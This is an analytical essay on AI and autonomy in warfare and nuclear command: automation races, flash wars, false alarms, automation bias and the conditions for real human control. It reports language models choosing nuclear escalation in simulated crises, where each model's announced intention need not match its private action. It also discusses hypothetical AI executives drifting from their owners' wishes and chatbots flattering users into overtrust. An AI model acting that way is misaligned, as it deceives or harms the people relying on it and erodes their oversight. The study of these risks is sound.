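Secure retaliation protects the slower side but does not necessarily reduce what the faster side gains. If the faster side scored 4 and the slower side 2, the states would again be in a game of chicken, where each wants to automate if the other holds back but not if the other has already automated. This may describe nuclear powers that cannot conquer each other but compete for influence elsewhere. The first to automate could win that competition, and the other might accept the loss.

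Better machines can make human command harder to preserve. Suppose that fewer accidents raise each state's score from 1 to 2 when both automate. If only one automates, it still scores 2 and the other scores 0. Automating now scores 2 whatever the rival does, so a government must be at least two-thirds confident that its rival will keep humans in command, instead of one-half, before it does the same. If the score when both automate reached 3, the states would lose nothing by automating together. The score might never get that high, however, if the harm comes from the pressure that fast forces put on each other and not from machine error.

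### Where each version applies

The scores of 4 and 0 fit conventional engagements in which the faster side destroys the slower one. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) argues that an autonomous aircraft would have a decisive edge in air combat because it avoids the delay of a radio link. An occasional error does much less harm than losing every engagement, so a force has reason to automate even if its rival has not.

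The scores of 2 and 0 fit a confrontation in which automation brings some advantage but also accidents and alarm, while the slower side remains exposed. Robert Work described a similar position in 2016, while he was still in office. He said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare, but that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how best to compete. A government that thought automation was always better would have no reason to wait for its competitor, unless its restraint was only a public position.

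The scores of 2 and 2 fit the decision to launch nuclear weapons when both states could still retaliate after a first strike. A state that automates this decision gains little and adds the risk of a false launch, while the slower state survives.

The same two states can play all three versions of the game at once. They might race to automate their drones, watch each other nervously for signs of automating early warning, and leave nuclear launch to their leaders. The game treats each choice separately, but in a war, the results of one may change the scores in another.

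It also leaves out time. With scores of 4 and 0, suppose that the rival notices after a year and automates too. The state that moved first gains one point in that year and loses two points in every later year, so a patient government might hold back. It has this reason for restraint only if the rival would notice. Altmann and Sauer observe that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside and differ only in a software setting. A government might therefore hope to keep its lead for years, while its rival has little basis for estimating *p*.

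### Why autonomous weapons could spread quickly

The physicist Altmann and the political scientist Sauer distinguish two ways autonomous weapons could make the world less stable. One is an arms race, and the other is crisis instability, in which states face pressure to attack quickly or find a confrontation escalating beyond their control.

Altmann and Sauer based their argument about arms races on how easy autonomy is to acquire. A nuclear weapon needs ores, centrifuges and a huge state programme, whereas autonomy is largely software, which anyone can copy and spies can steal over a network. Civilian industry develops much of the rest. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, had helped cut the price of lidar, a laser sensor that maps a vehicle's surroundings, from five figures to a few hundred dollars. Between 2001 and 2016, the number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten.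 Altmann and Sauer concluded that if one leading state deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely follow.

In the game, the score of 4 would therefore not last long. This should discourage a government from moving first, but one that expects its rival to move soon has little reason to wait. Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and argue for a ban, so they have a policy to defend. The war in Ukraine supports their claims about the spread of drones, but it gives less support to their claims about full autonomy because those drones still had human operators in 2026.

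Horowitz analysed the same problem in a 2019 article and talk. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises the talk, which examined how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and the stability of deterrence by operating faster and by reducing human control over battlefield choices. Speed and reduced human control do not always go together. A ship's automatic missile defence is very fast, but the captain decides when to turn it on. An underwater drone that waits for months before choosing a target could be slow and under almost no human control.

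Better judgement in automated weapons reduces the control problem, that a weapon may attack something its commander would have spared, but in the enemy's weapons it increases the speed problem, that a government could lose a war before it had time to think.

### Swarms at close range

Altmann and Sauer worry most about a crisis in which two drone swarms are deployed close together while their governments are on the edge of war. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of attack, because waiting may mean losing the whole swarm. It might mistake sunlight for a rocket flame, or an abrupt manoeuvre for the start of an attack, and open fire. The other swarm would then respond to a real attack.

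An army can test its own swarm, even against a copy, but it cannot properly rehearse an encounter with an enemy swarm because it does not have the enemy's software. During the Cold War, people had at least a few minutes to check whether an alarm was false, but they would have no time to do so with two swarms a few hundred metres apart.

Swarms might also tempt a government to attack deliberately. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms spare the attacker's soldiers, could be cheap, and are hard to stop when they come from many directions at once. In October 2016, the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, small aircraft that fighter jets can release in flight. Such drones can carry only a few hundred grams of explosive, but that could be enough to kill a leader or damage an antenna. None of these features is new by itself, but together they give an advantage to the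 side that attacks first.

These pressures arise only between roughly matched opponents. Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. A powerful state might use its swarms more readily against a weak one, but the weak state would have no swarm that could respond at machine speed.

### The stock-market comparison

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share prices in New York suddenly collapsed. Automated high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds, played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too violently, helped stop the fall. By analogy, a "flash war" would be a conflict that automated systems escalate before humans can intervene. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that current American rules, which emphasise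 human judgement, may not adequately address this danger.

Interactions between automated systems can run out of control even when no system malfunctions. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million by reacting to each other, although each program presumably followed its owner's instructions.

The same thing could happen with military force. Suppose each side's software answers every attack with 10 percent more force than it received, a rule that might seem moderate to the officers who approved it. After one round, in which both sides respond once, the level of force is 21 percent higher. After 37 rounds it has grown more than a thousandfold. Leaders would have about a day and a half to stop the process before then if each round took an hour, but only about six minutes if each took ten seconds.

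The comparison with markets is weak in several ways, and some of the differences suggest that war is less prone to rapid escalation. A trade is only information, whereas a missile takes time to reach its target and the army then has to replace it. A conflict could run through 37 rounds in six minutes only in cyberspace or between forces that were already armed and close together. Most wars also involve long preparation, during which leaders could intervene.

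Other differences make war look more dangerous. Trading programs interact all day, and Altmann and Sauer note that small crashes and interventions are routine, so firms and regulators have plenty of experience with them. Rival military systems would seldom interact before a war. Mistakes in war are also harder to reverse. The $23.7 million textbook never sold and the seller could correct its price, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

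The most important difference is that a stock exchange has an authority that can stop all traders at once. Altmann and Sauer point out that no such authority exists between states. Scharre similarly told 80,000 Hours that there is no good way to call a timeout in warfare.

Each side could still build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, such as a rule that a swarm stops firing after a minute until an officer approves more. But if only one side's swarm stops, the other side can destroy it. Deciding whether to install such a rule is therefore much like deciding whether to keep humans in command in the first place. A government would accept the rule more readily if its forces could survive the pause.

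### From fast conventional war to nuclear danger

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends to escalate, and inadvertent when it intends an action but does not expect the enemy to see it as crossing a line. Accidental escalation covers mistakes and unauthorised attacks. A single chain of events can include more than one type, as when a president deliberately orders a launch in response to a false alarm.

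More accurate machines would mainly prevent accidents. They would do less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because a system can hit the radar its commander chose without anyone on its side realising that the enemy also uses it to watch for nuclear missiles.

Fast conventional fighting can lead to nuclear use by reducing the time leaders have to respond. If a war that once took three weeks to threaten a country's capital and command bunkers could now do so in two days, the country's leaders would have much less time to learn what had happened, consult allies and make an offer to the enemy. They might also fear being killed or cut off from their forces before they had decided anything.

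*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that speed makes leaders more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and less likely to use slower, more careful reasoning, which he called System 2. Horowitz thinks that other fast technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, could create similar time pressure. In his view, AI is different because people are also tempted to trust an algorithm too much and leave the judgement to it.

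A government in this position might adopt launch on warning, which would make it rely more heavily on its warning sensors. But by then the conventional war would have made those sensors less reliable. Some radars would have stopped working, and staff would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a conventional strike or the start of a nuclear attack.

Pre-delegation would avoid that dependence but let more people make the decision. If each of 20 commanders had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of firing by mistake during the crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 2 percent. Fast fighting would also make a commander more likely to lose contact with leaders who were still alive, and therefore to conclude wrongly that they were dead.

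This kind of escalation can happen without anyone automating a nuclear weapon. With pre-delegation, a human still makes every nuclear decision, though under worse conditions and perhaps at a lower rank. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch would therefore do little to reduce this danger.

The Pentagon's priorities make that gap more important. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" while the department concentrates on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Work on nuclear systems continues in areas such as cybersecurity. These priorities ease the concern about machines launching nuclear weapons, but planning and intelligence help set the pace of conventional war.

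*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), quotes Horowitz as seeing "some risk" from greater automation in early warning but a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from conventional uses of autonomy. He said that fighting at machine speed can lead to faster defeat as well as faster victory.

Altmann and Sauer describe a more direct link, in which swarms could attack a nuclear force's missile launchers, command posts, antennas and sensors. Even if the side with the swarms doubted that this would disarm its enemy, or did not want to try, the possibility could make the enemy nervous enough to put its nuclear weapons on higher alert.

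### Ways in which automation could slow a crisis

Faster machines can also give people more time to decide. If software recognised a missile launch two minutes sooner, the president would have two more minutes. Horowitz suggests that this could reduce the mental load on leaders and let them reason more carefully. It might also help them to recognise a false warning. A government can therefore want machines to speed up detection while people take longer to decide on the response.

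The benefit of better detection depends on what the enemy does with the same technology. If better detection adds two minutes and faster weapons remove five, leaders have three minutes less to decide. Earlier warning of a missile also does little for a government that fears conventional defeat, because its problem is how quickly its army is collapsing.

Armed forces have reasons to be cautious about automation, since they want their weapons to work, test them extensively, and dislike losing control of anything that can cause mass destruction. Horowitz therefore doubts that even a military that feared a decapitation strike would fully automate its early warning. He thinks the greatest danger would come if AI improved enough to excite governments but not enough to be safe. If progress were very slow, governments would not deploy the systems, and if it were very fast, the systems might become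 reliable before governments deployed them.

That argument applies to accidents, but less so to the fear of sudden defeat. This fear would grow as the enemy's systems improved, because a fast, reliable army is more threatening than an equally fast one that makes errors such as shooting down its own aircraft.

Scharre was particularly reluctant to remove humans from decisions that could widen a war. A government can tell its officers to defend themselves but not to start a war. The instruction is ambiguous, but it works because a person can consider the wider situation and do their best. Scharre doubted that adding autonomous systems to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it safer. He allowed that AI might one day understand such guidance as well as people do, so this objection applies to machines that can't. But he thought human control would probably still have value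 even if AI became better at thinking than people.

### What war games have found

No two states have fought a war with autonomous forces on both sides, so researchers have used war games to study how one might unfold. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by the RAND Corporation in 2020, describes a game about a future crisis in East Asia. Human players represented the governments involved, and their forces included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their forces in order to signal resolve, much as Schelling might have predicted.

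RAND's researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals states use to deter each other, and especially at recognising attempts to de-escalate. They also suggested that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. A government that risks soldiers rather than drones has more to lose, which shows that it cares about the outcome.

This was one exploratory game in which people had to imagine how the machines would behave. It shows how high-speed systems could turn a crisis into a war, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. It also predates the capable language models that researchers have since used as players or advisers in crisis games.

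In *Wargame of Drones*, a later and narrower study, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave groups of national security professionals similar crises but varied whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups escalated less after losing a drone, a pattern he calls "remote-controlled restraint". He also supported this finding with a survey experiment and historical cases. Because he deliberately varied the type of aircraft, the comparison gives better evidence of cause than a single game can.

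Earlier games point to the opposite effect. Altmann and Sauer cite exercises from 2016 by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, as confirming that uncrewed systems make governments more willing to use force. The two findings are compatible, because drones could cause more confrontations while making each one less likely to escalate. If drones halved the chance that an incident led to war, the overall risk would rise by half if the number of incidents tripled, but fall by a quarter if it grew by only 50 percent.

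Lin-Greenberg's finding also depends on human command. The people in his games knew that no pilot had died and chose a milder response. A system that automatically attacked whatever had fired on its drones would not moderate its response unless someone had programmed it to. Replacing pilots with drones may therefore make a crisis safer, but that benefit could disappear if the response to a loss is also automated.

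### Whether leaders would hand over command for good

The AI researcher Andrew Critch doubts that keeping humans in the loop would be enough to prevent an accidental war. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells two versions of a story about a flash war between two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for an attack. In the first, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the second, human teams watch the systems under public orders to retaliate, and a malfunction misinforms one team, with the same result.

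Critch, who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, argues that the danger comes from the structure of the situation, in which each side deters a huge threat with another huge threat. He calls this an agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A more accurate detection system would help, but so would less distrust between the countries or a better way to de-escalate.

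The human version of Critch's story depends on the team obeying its orders. A person may doubt a warning even under strict orders, as the Soviet duty officer did in 1983. The example is therefore strongest against human command in which people have formal authority but are not permitted to use their judgement. Critch also recognises that a war that unfolds slowly gives peacemakers more chances to intervene.

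In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI, argued that leaders would be unlikely to stumble into such a disaster. If AI systems were loyal enough not to deceive their own governments, they would warn leaders that a conflict was likely to kill them. He also argued that bargaining is feasible because a few powers dominate the world economy and AI. But he also wrote that the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks", though he thought they probably would not.

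Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, replied by describing a flash war in which nobody knowingly takes such a risk. Leaders delegate military decisions to AI systems they wrongly believe are highly competent. The systems sincerely recommend committing to retaliate at the slightest provocation, and the leaders agree. Something triggers the commitments, and the leaders do not intervene, either because the fighting moves too fast or because they decide the systems are still their best hope.

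Shulman found it implausible that leaders would make "such complete (and irreversible!) delegation to such incompetent systems". He thought an AI good enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be fairly good at predicting that the arrangement would end in catastrophe. Bargaining could still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but the outcome should not surprise anyone.

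Clifton was less sure that leaders would judge the systems correctly. They might see an AI outperform people in many fields and assume it was equally good at managing a nuclear crisis. Competition might push them to deploy it before anyone had checked. He noted that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders assessed their systems accurately, it might be only because researchers had already built realistic simulations and tools for examining how the systems reason about their opponents.

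Shulman argues persuasively that a system with great general ability is unlikely to be hopeless at forecasting war, since skill in one area often comes with skill in another. But an accurate forecast prevents disaster only if leaders can act on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both governments could know that they would end up with a payoff of 1 each and still automate, because holding back alone would be worse. Foresight helps most when governments can use it to strike a bargain, which is why Shulman's point about the small number of leading powers is important.

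Clifton also distinguished whether leaders could take back control from whether they would want to. Suppose that two days into a war, overriding the machines would cut the chance of nuclear catastrophe from 5 to 2 percent but raise the chance of defeat from 20 to 60 percent. The override is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than about 13 times as bad as defeat. It probably would be for the country as a whole, but a ruler who expected to die in either case might leave the machines in charge.

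In this example, better machines would make an override less attractive because human interference would do more damage to the war effort. The off switch would still work perfectly, but the leader would have good reasons not to use it. A secure ability to retaliate would help here too, since it limits what the enemy can do to the country after a battlefield defeat.

Leaders might also lose control without deciding to give it up. In the same discussion, Critch described a company whose board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to keep it in line with the board's wishes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gradually drops them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but they fail to agree to do so. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such a race between two or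 more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that an AI which keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want is misaligned. In his view, the remedy is to build systems that do what their owners want, and competitive pressure is too weak to cause the disaster without misalignment. Critch replied that the drift could come from boards that each accepted a small loss of control to keep up with the others. Better technology would solve most of the problem if Christiano is right, but not if Critch is right that owners are giving up control to gain speed.

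An army could follow the same course by dropping human approvals one at a time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, warns that ensuring humans can keep pace with war becomes harder as autonomous weapons spread and purchasing commitments deepen. An army that had disbanded its planning staffs could still order its machines to stop, but nobody would be ready to take over the machines' work.

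## How much the human in the loop decides

An officer can keep the formal right to approve an attack and still have little influence over it. By the time the decision reaches him, machines may have determined what he sees, how he understands it, which responses he considers and how many minutes he has to decide.

### What a machine can settle first

A missile warning begins when satellites and radars detect an object. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that in the United States, software already does part of this work and human operators interpret the results. AI could also classify what the sensors detect. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by assessing whether an object was a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Operators can question only the alarms that reach their screens,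 so they cannot reconsider an object that the software has already discarded.

The likelihood that an alarm is genuine depends on the political situation as well as the sensor. Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be genuine. In a severe crisis, when the chance is one in 100, about nine in ten would be genuine. Because the screen would look the same on both nights, the officer has to supply the political context, which Agahi thinks AI systems may lack.

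Software can also shape the list of responses. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days and were dropped after longer discussion. A program that produced four options within seconds would supply the first ideas a leader hears. If it left out "wait for the next radar report", a leader under pressure might not notice.

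Faster analysis should leave people more time to think, but only if commanders don't use the time saved to speed up the operation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions what human control means once decisions come so fast that people must rely on AI to keep up.

### Two false alarms

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

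Petrov reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Even so, he later described his decision as roughly a fifty-fifty guess. He contributed an idea of what a real attack would look like, which the satellite could not provide, and he was willing to act on it while still unsure.

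*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to establish, because he had no authority to order a launch. His superiors would have had to believe his report, and the country's leaders would have had to order retaliation. Those leaders might have been more willing than usual to retaliate, since Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and relations with the United States were very bad.

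The American false alarm of 9 November 1979 looked much more like a real war. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters and in the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected any missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack. Data from a training exercise had somehow entered the live warning system.

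Petrov's reasoning would not have helped the Americans, because the exercise simulated the kind of attack a strategist would expect. They were able to dismiss the alarm by comparing the computer's picture with the sensor data.

New technology could make that comparison easier or harder. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources, and that AI could spot readings that point to a faulty sensor. Such software might have noticed in 1979 that no radar data supported the attack shown on the screens. But if the software that combined the data was itself faulty, and officers saw only its output, they would have nothing to check it against.

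### When people trusted the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence or their own judgement should make them doubt it. It can lead them to follow bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. In April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

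*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, to which an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The army was therefore partly responsible for the crew's trust in the machine.

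Distrust of automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

In a more recent case, CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because they believed it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the story rests on four anonymous sources. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot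 to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials found the error in the intelligence report shortly before the planned operation.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, gives more of CNN's account. The intelligence was "entirely false", military planes were already in the air, and one source believed the incident had "almost started a war", though nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

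Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias, though he acknowledges that CNN did not explain how the analyst used the AI or how the error came to light. The chatbot may have invented a fact that the analyst failed to check, or the analyst may have given it bad information. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

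People were in the loop throughout. An analyst wrote the report, commanders acted on it, and no machine had the authority to send the planes. People also stopped the operation, so the incident is evidence both that human checks can fail and that a later check can still work.

### The disputed role of AI at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Agahi puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The school was among the roughly 1,000 targets that US forces struck that day with help from Maven, targeting software made by the American company Palantir.

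The cause is less certain. Keating writes that outdated data in the system probably caused the strike, but that questions remain about Maven's role. Agahi is more critical and treats the strike as an example of the danger of trusting AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

Outdated data would have misled human planners as well. AI would be partly responsible if, for example, the software hid the age of the information, or sped up the work so much that nobody had time to look for a newer photograph. Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. This suggests that the earlier version checked less, but it does not prove that another check would have saved the school.

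A similar dispute concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, although it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

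If Kahn and colleagues are right, people made the most important decision when they set the rules rather than when they approved each target. A commander who accepts a 10 percent error rate for a list of 1,000 people accepts about 100 mistaken identifications before anyone reviews a name.

### Experiments on automation bias

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to machine advice in a military task. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy.

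After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten more aircraft. Part of each aircraft was hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and either had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was correct.

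People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

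These differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who performs no better than chance may be wise to take advice from a well-tested system. The top of the scale also includes only the 25 participants who correctly answered both questions about how AI works.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials in these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When they counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other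 differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had completed its testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. The cadets were volunteers on a university course and faced neither an enemy nor pressure from a superior.

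Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people each completed five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which would give about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total. They count 1,592, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, where keeping that answer is not a rejection of the advice.

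Chatbots may be harder to resist than the simple adviser in these experiments, because they can explain and flatter. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research in which users relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a chatbot's agreeable manner gave people false confidence in their existing beliefs.

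Better machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Total errors may still fall. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 percent of cases and its operator catches half of the errors, while a better system is wrong in 1 percent and its operator, who has stopped paying attention, catches only a tenth. The final error rate drops from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, but the operator now corrects the system in only 0.1 percent of cases, down from 5 percent.

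### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. At first, enthusiasm exceeds performance and automation bias is most likely. Accidents and disappointments then produce a "trust gap", in which trust lags behind performance. With enough experience, users reach calibration, when their expectations match what the system can do.

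Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, in which leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In missile warning, undertrust could lead officers to ignore a system that had correctly identified a false alarm. But he also thinks a small trust gap could help guard against automation bias there.

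Trust does not always go through the stages in order. Horowitz notes that trust in some technologies, such as DVD players, grew steadily with their performance. People may also be at different stages, so a sceptical general can depend on an analyst who trusts everything a chatbot produces.

Officers will find it especially hard to calibrate their trust in nuclear warning systems, because they can learn from experience how often a system gives false alarms but not how it performs in a real attack. If the armed forces replace the underlying model every year, even the officers' experience of false alarms may soon be out of date.

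### Language models in nuclear crisis games

In February 2026, newspapers reported that AI models had used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

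Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The 95 percent is the share of games, 20 of 21, in which at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or went beyond it. On Payne's scale, threatening to destroy cities ranks above carrying out a limited strike, so the count may include games in which the models only made threats. A state reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and the game's random accidents raised it.

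The prompts pushed the models towards escalation. In one, the enemy might launch within hours, the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, a defeated government would be overthrown and its leaders imprisoned or executed. In a third, backing down would cause allies to defect. None of the seven scenarios offered a reward for compromise.

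The scoring had the same effect. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models did not see the numbers behind the actions, but they saw the results of each turn. This makes it less surprising that they never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. No humans played under the same rules, so nobody can tell how much of the aggression came from the models rather than the game.

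In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in one of six and lost every time it faced another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level in all eight and won six. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But the model seemed restrained in one set of tests and was extremely aggressive in the other, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify it as a safe adviser.

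AI Frontiers objects that such studies examine a situation that will not arise, because no leader would hand a nuclear decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Leaders have strong reasons to keep that power, so the 95 percent figure is a poor guide to the chance that an AI will launch a nuclear weapon.

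The objection is weaker when AI influences what leaders believe before they form a judgement. In CNN's account of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's error reached commanders inside an intelligence report, which they had no obvious reason to treat as AI output. Nobody asked a chatbot whether to board the ship. A president could reject every recommendation from an AI and still rely on human advisers who had used one. Payne's games had no human leaders, so they cannot measure this influence. A better test would give human teams the same crisis with and without AI advice and compare their decisions.

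### Conditions for real control

A person checking a machine needs enough time to investigate. In 1979, American officers took about six minutes to establish that a missile warning was false, even though they only had to contact their own sensor stations. That would use most of a decision window of less than ten minutes. A government that wants a real check therefore has to protect the time for it, for example by ensuring that its forces can survive an attack and retaliate later.

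The person checking a machine's output also needs evidence from another source. If two independent systems each miss one error in 100, they will both miss the same error once in 10,000 cases. But if half of those misses come from a flaw that the systems share, such as the same faulty training data, they will both miss about one error in 200. A second AI system from the same supplier may therefore add little safety. Officers need access to the original sensor readings, and intelligence reports need labels showing which parts came from AI and how old the underlying data are.

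An officer who doubts a warning also has to be allowed to act on that doubt. Petrov's superiors did not punish him for calling the alarm false, but by his own account they later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the incident. A force that wants its officers to question machines has to accept that the officers will sometimes be wrong, and protect those who refuse in good faith. The authority to refuse would matter even if the machine never misread a sensor, because a leader might reject an accurate recommendation for political reasons, such as a chance to negotiate.

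Training should include machine errors, which the Patriot crew's training had neglected. Commanders could insert false warnings and bad target recommendations into exercises and record how many their staff catch. Staff may approve every recommendation because the system is excellent, but if they also approve the planted errors, their approval is worthless as a check. Exercises should also include correct but surprising advice, so that officers do not learn to reject everything.

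The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed in September 2026 that all nuclear-armed states conduct fail-safe reviews that account for AI. Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent the accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that people make the central judgements and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used. The organisation warns that AI may undermine all three assumptions, and that reviewers have to look beyond the launch system to intelligence, targeting and other software that shapes what leaders believe.

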